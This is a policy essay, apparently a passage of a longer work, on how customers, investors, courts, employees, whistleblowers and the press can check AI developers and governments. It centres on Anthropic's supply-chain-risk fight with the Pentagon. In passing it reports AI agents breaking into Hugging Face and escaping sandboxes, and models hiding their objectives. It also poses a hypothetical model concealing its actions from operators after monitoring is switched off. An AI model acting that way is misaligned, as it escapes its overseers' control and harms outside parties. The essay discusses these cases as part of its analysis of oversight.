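A bank that buys an AI model can write limits on the use of its data into the contract, ask for an independent audit of the supplier's security, and leave when the contract ends. Large buyers sometimes get what they want quickly. In 2023 many businesses worried that authors and artists would sue them over material their AI tools had produced. By the end of that year Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had promised to defend business customers against such suits.

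That promise protected the paying customers. Customers have less reason to ask how a developer tests its unreleased models, because an escaped model would probably hurt someone else. No frontier developer is publicly known to have made its customers a comparable promise about containing its models, though most large contracts are private.

Customers also seem slow to punish a company for a failure that did not hurt them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, yet thezvi judged that Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI that quarter, mainly because users disliked several of Anthropic's recent models. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% in the quarter. Its own agents had also broken into other organizations, so a customer who cared about containment had no obvious alternative.

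Consumers may act on principle faster than business customers do. Days after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI signed its own deal, Anthropic's Claude app reached the top of Apple's US download chart. But a phone user can switch apps in a minute, while a company that has built its software around one model may need months.

### What investors can demand

Shareholders elect directors, vote on proposals and can sell their shares. A falling share price hurts managers because they own stock and pay their staff with it. American law also requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe its main risks, and investors can sue if the description is misleading.

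Investors have seldom used these powers to make AI safer. In 2024 a union group asked Apple's shareholders to vote for a report on how the company used AI and what ethical rules it followed. The proposal failed with 37.5% of the vote, a high share for one that management opposed. The most forceful investor campaign at a frontier developer supported its chief executive against its board. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

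When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, its section on risks ran to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in the filing Meta made before its own listing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its coding and safety research. The company warned that misbehaving models could corrupt that work, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also said that its models had become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". New models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

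Such warnings also protect the company, because an investor who loses money after an accident will find it hard to claim that nobody mentioned the danger. Still, few AI laws require a developer to write down, under threat of lawsuits, that it may be losing the ability to check its own models.

Anthropic's public offering gives new shareholders very little power. The seven founders will hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, leaving 49.9% for all the ordinary shares together, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A new safety rule proposed by public shareholders would fail without the founders' support, even if every public shareholder voted for it.

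An independent trust, meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board. It cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. The board also has a safety and risk committee, which consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

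Anthropic told investors that its public-benefit purpose might lead it to delay or give up profitable opportunities. But thezvi notes that Anthropic did not commit to slowing development on its own. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, and it wants the rest of the industry to join in any further steps. Investors therefore can't force the founders to be more careful, drop a costly precaution, or accept a government's terms.

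Secret work weakens the disclosure rules, because securities regulations keep classified information out of public filings. Investors may still learn how much a secret program has lost. In July 2025 the defense contractor Lockheed Martin reported a $950 million loss on a classified aircraft program, without telling shareholders what had gone wrong. It reported other losses at the same time, and its shares fell about 10% that day.

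### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government, and that September it insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses". This account comes from Anthropic's court papers, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

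In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they were removing the company from the federal supply chain.

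On March 3 Hegseth formally found that Claude was a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from defense work on security grounds. His department ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days and told contractors to stop using it in military work. The label put pressure on Anthropic through some of its own business customers.

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

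| | San Francisco trial court | Appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A defense procurement law | The 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | March 27: blocks the label and the wider ban during the case | April 8: leaves the label in force during the case |
| Main ruling | August 27: the label is unlawful | September 25: the label is lawful, by two votes to one |

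In April the appeals judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, and they sped up the case. But they thought one company's financial loss mattered less than avoiding interference in how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether the label was lawful, but because of the war it left the label in place for almost six months.

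The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, ruled in August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond. She found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models on national security systems. She also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with its stated fear of sabotage, since officials had kept discussing Anthropic's newer Mythos model with the company. But according to MeriTalk, she wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

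The ruling did not affect the label under the other statute. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responded that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Four weeks after Lin's decision, the Washington court agreed with him.

### A veto or a product description

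At the May hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, argued that Anthropic wanted "an operational veto" over lawful uses of its technology. She said the software might contain limits "that the government isn't aware of". The department had grown more worried when an Anthropic executive raised concerns about using Claude in an overseas mission. Officials feared that the software might stop working and endanger soldiers' lives, according to a passage of the opinion in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*.

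Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that the company could not alter its models without the military's permission and had no wish to second-guess operations. He said the military could decline to buy Claude if it was unsuitable, and that Hegseth should have tried something less drastic than a label governments normally use for companies tied to adversaries. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports both sides' arguments.

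The judges disagreed over the word "manipulate". The 2018 act covers the risk that someone might "sabotage" a product, insert an unwanted function, or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He did not question the company's "noble intentions", but said the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

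By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model, its theoretical ability to send updates, and Claude's refusal of some tasks before Anthropic fixed the problem.

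This reading could affect many companies besides Anthropic, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons. If refusal training counts as manipulation, the department could consider the same label for any supplier whose safeguards block something the department wants to do, though it would still have to find a national security risk. Developers now have a reason to remove refusals from the versions they sell to the military.

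On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" against every government contractor. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. A think tank aligned with Trump opposed it, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models. On November 18, the government told the court that the case raised no legal question broad enough to need rehearing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had become public by early December.

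### Orders the president can place

Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its technology. Lin pointed out that this would have treated the company as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

The Defense Production Act lets the president require a firm to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them before other customers' orders. In 2020 the first Trump administration used it to order General Motors to make ventilators. Willful disobedience is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The act also protects a firm from paying damages for complying, so a private customer whose order arrives late because of a government order may have no claim.

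Presidents can use the Defense Production Act to get information as well as goods. In 2023 President Joe Biden used it to order developers to report large training runs and safety test results. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

It is much less clear whether the government could have forced Anthropic to supply a model without its two limits. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a firm reject an order for something it doesn't sell, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that an unrestricted Claude was a different product, and that its limits on use were regular terms of sale. The government could have replied that it wanted the existing model and that a firm can't use its terms to control military operations. The Commerce Department can also override the right to reject. If the government had ordered Anthropic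 to retrain the model, the company would probably have objected that this was compelled speech. Hegseth chose the supply-chain label instead, so no court had to answer these questions.

The Washington Post reported that Hegseth and his deputy discussed using the act to press the chipmaker Nvidia's board to bring back its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to a summary by Attack of the Fanboy. That would be a still looser reading of the act. Huang resigned in November 2026 during a criminal inquiry into a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. He denies wrongdoing. One administration official said the act could be used to force Nvidia to move production to military projects as a warning. A Pentagon official said these conversations "never happened", and it is unclear whether anyone passed a threat on to the board.

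Two experts doubted that the act could do this. Peter Harrell, a lawyer at Georgetown, saw no clear way to install a chief executive with it. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute said it mainly lets the government put its orders first, and that export controls would have given officials better leverage. A threat can work without being legally sound, though, because a company may give in rather than spend months in court while its share price falls.

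Nvidia's shareholders did not clearly make the company more careful either. The scandal was pulling down the stock market, and Trump saw Huang as the person who could steady it. The board had promised that a new compliance chief would answer to the directors. A week after Huang's return, the board had the compliance chief report to Huang as well, and put a new national security chief under him alone, according to an opinion article in Observer.

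### Cutting off the customers

The government had already imposed export controls on Anthropic in June because officials believed there was a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards. The controls led Anthropic to suspend that model and Mythos 5 for all its customers.

The officials may have been right, and if so, the state stopped a dangerous release faster than any customer or court could have. Businesses that used the models lost access to them and had no say in the decision. A firm whose products the government can withdraw this way has a strong reason to keep officials happy, including in a dispute over how the military uses its models.

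### The government as a shareholder

Since January 2025, federal agencies have committed $30.8 billion to 49 deals that give the government shares or similar interests in companies, according to Observer. In the best known, the government acquired 9.9% of Intel in August 2025, mostly in return for grants it had already promised the company. It got no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board, with limited exceptions.

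That promise makes it slightly harder for other shareholders to defeat Intel's directors. If every share voted, a safety proposal that the board opposed would normally need just over half the votes to pass. If 9.9% always went to the board, the proposal would need about 55% of the rest. A 5% stake, the size Altman has suggested for AI companies, would raise the requirement to about 53%. At Anthropic, such a stake would make no difference on general matters, since the founders already have a majority.

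A small stake can give a government far more control than its size suggests if it comes with special powers. A single "golden" share let the U.S. government keep a U.S. Steel plant open. An Observer article proposes conditions on federal investments, including a security officer whom the chief executive can't dismiss and who can stop any shipment. A government could attach similar conditions on AI safety, such as outside tests of unreleased models, but it could just as easily demand that a company remove its limits on military use.

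### When a supplier can afford to refuse

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because most of its money came from elsewhere. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, less than 1% of the $35 billion it earned in the year to September 2026. Anthropic says the Pentagon's security-risk label cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, but it kept growing and went ahead with its share offering. A firm that depended on defense contracts might not have survived the same treatment.

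The refusal did less to restrain the Pentagon, which says it had moved most of its classified work to other vendors by September. If OpenAI has described its contract accurately, that contract kept limits like Anthropic's.

A supplier has the most leverage when no rival can match its model. Officials, for example, kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos while calling the company a security risk. But a government also has the most reason to compel or take over a supplier it can't replace. The April ruling suggests that judges might give such a supplier little help in a long war.

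A state that buys its AI keeps a weak version of this check. A supplier can refuse a use and force the government to argue its case in open court, which no state laboratory could do. The check weakens as rivals become willing to take the work or the supplier comes to depend on government money. It ends once the state can lawfully compel the supplier or no longer needs one.

The September ruling also makes it riskier for a supplier to correct its own mistakes. Suppose a developer learned that its model on a classified network was deceiving its operators, and wanted to disable some of the model's abilities until it knew why the model was doing this. The department might well agree. But if the department refused and the developer insisted, officials could point out that the majority said they could reasonably fear a supplier changing its model so that it no longer did what the military had paid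 for.

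## Employees who refuse, resign or report

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. When a company accepts such terms, its engineers can still leave for a rival, refuse the work together, or tell outsiders what they know. Any of these can hurt an AI company badly, because few people know how to train a frontier model.

Rivals compete hard for those people. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses. California courts refuse to enforce most contracts that stop an employee from joining a competitor, so an engineer who dislikes a project can soon do similar work elsewhere.

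A company can replace one engineer more easily than a whole team, so employees have more leverage if they refuse together. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which helped to bring back Sam Altman. But the staff were opposing the board that oversaw him, so collective refusal doesn't always lead to more oversight.

Telling outsiders is riskier. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of OpenAI shares at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. It also reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Her former colleagues probably can't tell which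 account is true, and some may keep quiet.

### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used software to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Google supplied some of the software, and many of its employees learned about the contract early in 2018. Several thousand signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned.

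In June 2018 Google said it would let the contract lapse the next year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that broke international norms. That October it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because the work might conflict with those principles.

The Pentagon lost one supplier because of the protest, but other companies, including Palantir, took over the work. In 2024 an American military official said Maven had helped to find targets for airstrikes in Iraq and Syria.

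Google returned to military work in stages. In 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against its contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it dropped the pledge about weapons and surveillance, and by May 2026 it had agreed to put its models on classified networks. By then Google had cut thousands of jobs, and several rivals wanted the same military contracts.

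The 2018 protest also depended on staff knowing about the project. Google's engineers could read about much of one another's work and discuss it on internal message boards. In a classified project, an engineer who objects may not be allowed to tell a coworker why.

### What a security clearance changes

Anyone who gets access to classified information signs a secrecy agreement that lasts for life. Intelligence staff also agree to pre-publication review, in which they show the government anything they write about their work before publishing it.

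In 1977 Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the agency's failures during the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. The government did not claim in court that the book contained secrets, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) that he had broken his agreement and had to hand over everything he earned from the book, about $140,000. A cleared AI researcher who resigned could probably say in general terms that AI is dangerous, as the Anthropic researcher did in September 2026, but she could not safely describe what she had seen the model do.

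The government can also take a clearance away. Thomas Egan lost his job as a laborer at a submarine base in Washington State after the Navy refused him a clearance over his criminal record and past drinking. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not examine whether the refusal was justified. Lower courts have since applied the ruling to many lawsuits over lost clearances. Courts can still hear a few constitutional claims, but the government may then invoke the state secrets privilege.

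Losing a clearance can end a career in military work, and one person's dissent can put colleagues' clearances at risk. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cyber defense agency who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. Trump also ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. Engineers planning a joint refusal at a defense contractor would have to consider that the government could suspend clearances across their company too.

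An engineer with a security clearance can still quit. The Defense Production Act excludes contracts of employment, so the president cannot use it to make her stay. Her skills would still be valuable to companies with unclassified work, but her threat to leave would be weaker if a single national project absorbed those companies. Congress could also restrict job changes in wartime, as the government did in 1943 for workers in essential industries.

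### Where a cleared employee can lawfully report

Most agencies have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who investigates complaints and reports to Congress. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 bars retaliation against most federal civilian employees who report lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to the public, but it excludes staff of the intelligence agencies.

In 1998 Congress gave those staff a separate route, which lets an employee or contractor take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general (Congressional Research Service, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections*, 2019). The 1998 law did not ban retaliation, but later laws did, and a 2018 law tried to close gaps in the protection of contractors' staff. People still disagree about whether these protections are enough, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). An employee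 who suffers reprisals can appeal to a panel of inspectors general, but the panel can only recommend a remedy.

Staff of ordinary defense contractors have stronger rights. They can report a substantial and specific danger to an inspector general or a member of Congress. If the company punishes them, they can complain to the inspector general and later sue before a jury. But National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) notes that these rules do not apply to the intelligence agencies. An engineer who maintains a model for the National Security Agency therefore lacks the right to a jury trial that an engineer doing the same work for the army has.

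Congress may close this gap. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to strengthen contractors' protections, and the House passed its own version in July. Both would protect people who refuse to break the law as well as people who report wrongdoing. FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* says that the House version does not cover intelligence work. *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026), from the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigned for the bill, says that both versions end the exemption.

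The House debated an amended Senate bill on November 30 but postponed the recorded vote, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). If the House approves the bill, the Senate would have to accept the changes before the new Congress begins in January, or lawmakers would have to start again.

### One report, step by step

Suppose an engineer works for an AI company that runs a model for an intelligence agency on a classified network. She discovers that the model has been hiding some of its actions from its operators. Her managers have switched off a monitoring tool because it slowed the model down. She wants to tell Congress and intends to obey the 1998 law.

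| Step | What should happen | How the report can stop |
|---|---|---|
| She tells her manager | He turns the monitoring back on | He calls it a technical disagreement and moves her off the project, so she cannot collect more evidence |
| She goes to the inspector general | He decides within 14 days whether her complaint is credible | He finds that it is not an "urgent concern", because the law leaves out differences of opinion about public policy |
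| The inspector general sends it to the head of the agency | The head passes it to the House and Senate intelligence committees within seven days | The head keeps it, and the law gives her no way to challenge this in court |
| If the inspector general rejects her complaint, she contacts the committees herself | She first notifies the head of the agency and follows instructions for protecting secrets | She gives up, because the agency's leaders would learn who she is |
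| The committees question officials in private | They make the agency restore the monitoring, or threaten its budget | Members lack the expertise to judge the danger, or agree that speed matters more |

In 2019, an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence did not forward it to Congress, because the Justice Department advised him that it did not meet the law's definition of an urgent concern. Atkinson then told the congressional intelligence committees that a complaint existed. The White House released it within weeks, and the House impeached Trump that December. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020.

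The 2019 complaint got through because an inspector general was willing to risk his job. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. In June 2026 many House Democrats opposed an anti-fraud bill because they feared it would increase political influence over inspectors general (Newhouse, 2026, *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence*).

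The engineer's company may also find it harder to answer the committees. On November 20, 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House "immediately" when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold whatever officials consider privileged, or risk losing their contracts. The order does not mention employees and cannot override the laws that protect them, but the laws for contractors' employees would not protect this engineer because she works for an intelligence agency.

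### Laws for AI company staff

California's SB 53 and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act were written for people inside AI companies.

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies |
| Danger they can report | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |
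| Status | In force since January 2026 | Pending since May 2025 |

SB 53 bans retaliation and requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights. Large developers must also give them a way to report anonymously. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law covers and weakened its safeguards.

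The high threshold leaves out many useful warnings. If an OpenAI employee had realized in June 2026 that the company's agents could get out of their sandbox, she might have had good evidence that a break-in was coming, but little evidence that it would kill dozens of people or cost $1 billion. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill's standard for this reason. It would protect a warning about a serious danger even if nobody had broken a law.

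Congress has not passed the federal bill. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the yearly defense bill. In July, a Senate motion to begin debate on the defense bill got 50 votes in favor and 46 against, MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported, but it needed 60 to pass. California's protections may not last, because a House package would replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

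Neither measure would do much for staff on classified projects. SB 53 excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, and a state cannot permit anyone to reveal federal secrets. The federal bill would cover staff of AI companies, so employees of a government laboratory would have to rely on other laws. Even an engineer at a company might gain little, because the bill covers retaliation by employers. If the government revoked her clearance, the company could say it had to take her off the project, and *Egan* would make it hard for a court to examine whether the revocation was a punishment.

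The House's defense bill might help more. It would set up a Defense Department program to track and fix problems with the department's AI systems. That would give engineers another place to report a fault, though the reports would stay inside the department.

### Dissent in the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up, and he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of spying. They let him go on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why, so the people most likely to agree with him never heard his reasons. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

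Other scientists stayed and objected in writing. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control of nuclear weapons harder. It recommended first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington, was told that the secretary of war was away, and left it with an aide. Days later, the four physicists advising the government's Interim Committee wrote that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb on Japan.

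Leo Szilard, a committee member, then wrote a petition asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard the detailed terms of surrender and refused them. Seventy scientists signed the final version on July 17. Szilard sent it through official channels to protect the secret, and it reached General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Groves held it until August 1, when Truman was in Germany. Truman probably never read it, and the first bomb fell on August 6. When Szilard asked to publish the petition after the war, the army classified it.

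These scientists were even harder to replace than AI researchers are today, but they did not change how the government used the bomb. They also disagreed with one another. In a July poll of 150 scientists in Chicago, 15% favored using the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily. The largest group, 46%, wanted a military demonstration in Japan before any full use.

Manhattan Project scientists had more influence once the bomb was public. Late in 1945 many of them lobbied Congress against a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge instead. But that commission later avoided testing milk near the Nevada test site so as not to alarm the public.

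### Duties that private staff lack

Supporters of a state program can reply that public employees have duties that engineers at private companies do not. Federal ethics rules require civil servants to report waste, fraud and abuse. Military officers swear to support the Constitution rather than the president, and they must disobey orders that are clearly illegal. Federal law also protects most civil servants who refuse to break a law, rule or regulation, and service members who contact Congress or an inspector general.

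The duty to refuse applies only to illegal orders, and an order to run a dangerous test may be legal. People can lose their jobs even for asking about legality. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

If a binding rule required monitoring on every model, a civil servant ordered to switch the monitoring off would have legal grounds to refuse, and a colleague could report the order as a violation rather than a difference of opinion. But agencies have a reason not to write binding safety rules, because they can be sued for breaking them.

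## Journalists, censorship and leak prosecutions

If officials ignore an engineer's secret report, she may call a journalist. To expose what she knows, the journalist needs her willingness to talk, documents or other evidence to support her account, and the freedom to publish. American law protects publication much better than it protects sources, so a government that wants to keep a program secret mostly pursues the people who talk.

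### Wartime censorship by agreement

In December 1941, less than two weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship and chose Byron Price, a senior editor at the Associated Press, to run it. Price's staff inspected letters and cables crossing the border and could stop them. He also issued a voluntary code that asked newspapers and radio stations to avoid subjects such as troop movements and war production unless a responsible official approved the story. Price had no power to fine or close a newspaper that ignored the code.

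In June 1943 he confidentially asked editors to publish nothing about atomic energy or certain elements, including uranium. He padded the list with elements that had nothing to do with the bomb.

A few stories got through. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* described a "forbidden city" in New Mexico, run by a scientist it called a second Einstein. General Groves considered having the reporter drafted, until he learned the man was in his sixties. That August a national radio program mentioned work on splitting the atom at Columbia University. Other news organizations left both stories alone. After the first atomic test lit up the New Mexico sky in July 1945, the army announced that an ammunition store had exploded, and newspapers printed that explanation.

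Groves had also hired William Laurence, the *New York Times* science reporter, to write the government's announcements. Laurence watched the first test and knew more about the bomb than any other journalist, but he could publish nothing until after Hiroshima. That September he wrote an article casting doubt on Japanese reports of radiation sickness.

Price's code worked because most editors supported the war and trusted him. The government had trouble punishing an editor who did not cooperate. In June 1942 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the navy had known Japan's plans before the Battle of Midway, which hinted that the Americans had broken a Japanese code. Prosecutors sought an indictment, but the navy would not tell the grand jury why the story mattered. Doing so would have confirmed the secret, and the jury declined to indict.

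### British notices and a secret injunction

Britain has run a voluntary system for advising the press on national security since 1912. A committee of officials and editors issues standing notices on subjects such as military operations, weapons and intelligence work, and asks journalists to seek advice before publishing on them. Editors may ignore the advice, but the Official Secrets Acts still apply.

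British judges can also stop a story in advance far more easily than American ones. In September 2023 a judge barred the press from reporting that the Ministry of Defence had lost a spreadsheet with details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. Many had worked with British forces, and the ministry feared that the Taliban would use the list to kill them. The order also forbade anyone to mention that it existed. Several journalists who already knew about the leak had to stay silent until July 2025, while the government secretly planned to bring thousands of Afghans to Britain. A British ministry might get a similar order after an AI accident if it persuaded a judge that publicity would endanger lives.

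### Orders not to publish

A prior restraint is a government order that stops publication in advance. American courts almost never allow one. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court voted five to four to reverse a state order shutting down a Minneapolis newspaper that had accused officials of protecting gangsters. But the Court said that in wartime a government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships.

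Forty years later the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government won a temporary order that stopped publication for about two weeks, until the Supreme Court ruled against the government, six to three. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a paper on how American courts might treat AI laws, takes this as the test that any ban on publishing AI research would have to pass.

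Several justices in the case stressed that Congress had not authorized such orders, so a statute might change the result. Justice Byron White also suggested that even if the government could not stop a newspaper from publishing, it could prosecute the newspaper afterward.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from unclassified sources, visits to weapons plants and interviews. The Atomic Energy Act lets the government ask for an injunction, and Judge Robert Warren granted one that March. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would limit free speech, but wrongly allowing it might help to cause a nuclear war.

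The magazine had to hold the article for more than six months. Then another newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court decided whether Warren was right.

### Information that is secret from birth

Information usually becomes secret when an official classifies it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, all information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons is secret until the government releases it, even if a private citizen with no clearance worked it out alone. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

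Mark and Scher think Congress could create a similar category for AI research, including work at universities and companies. They argue that nobody can take back a published method, and that nuclear secrecy may have helped keep the bomb from spreading. But they expect trouble in court, because judges would treat a ban on publishing research as a prior restraint. In 2025 they wrote that nobody had yet shown AI causing the kind of destruction that would justify one. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, but a court would be unlikely to consider the harm irreparable, because Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in.

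They also expect courts to treat training algorithms differently from model weights. The First Amendment probably protects the algorithms, because people write them in code that other people read and discuss, but probably not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. A government could therefore stop a company from releasing a model more easily than it could stop a researcher from explaining how the company trained it. Restrictions on AI research would be harder to enforce than those on nuclear research were, because a bomb-maker needs rare materials, while anyone can share AI research from a personal computer.

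Morland later objected that the Atomic Energy Act covers the use of nuclear weapons as well as their manufacture, so it restricts debate about the policy most likely to destroy the country. A similar rule for AI could restrict warnings about safety. If a researcher discovered that a training method teaches models to deceive their testers, the public should know about the danger, but someone could also misuse the method. Under a born-secret rule, she could not publish the finding without permission, even if she worked at a private company outside the state program.

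### What the Espionage Act punishes

The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give defense information to someone not entitled to it if the leaker has reason to believe that it could injure the United States or help a foreign country. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. Congress passed the act before the modern classification system existed and included no exception for disclosures that serve the public. Prosecutors must prove that the leak was deliberate, but not that the leaker wanted to do harm.

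Daniel Ellsberg gave the Pentagon Papers to the press. At his trial, his lawyer asked him why he had copied them, but the judge would not let him answer. In the next major press case, an appeals court rejected Samuel Morison's argument that Congress had aimed the Espionage Act only at spies.

| Person | What they disclosed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Ellsberg | Secret history of the Vietnam War | Judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct |
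| Samuel Morison | Satellite photographs of a Soviet shipyard | Two-year sentence in 1985; pardon in 2001 |
| Chelsea Manning | Hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic files | 35-year sentence in 2013; release in 2017 |
| Edward Snowden | Mass surveillance by the National Security Agency | Charges in 2013; lives in Russia |
| Reality Winner | Report on Russian hacking of election systems | Sentence of more than five years in 2018 |
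| Julian Assange | Manning's files, published by WikiLeaks | Guilty plea in 2024, after five years in a British prison |

Assange is the only person in the table who published secrets he received rather than leaking them from inside. Because he pleaded guilty, no appeals court has ruled on whether the First Amendment protects a journalist who does the same.

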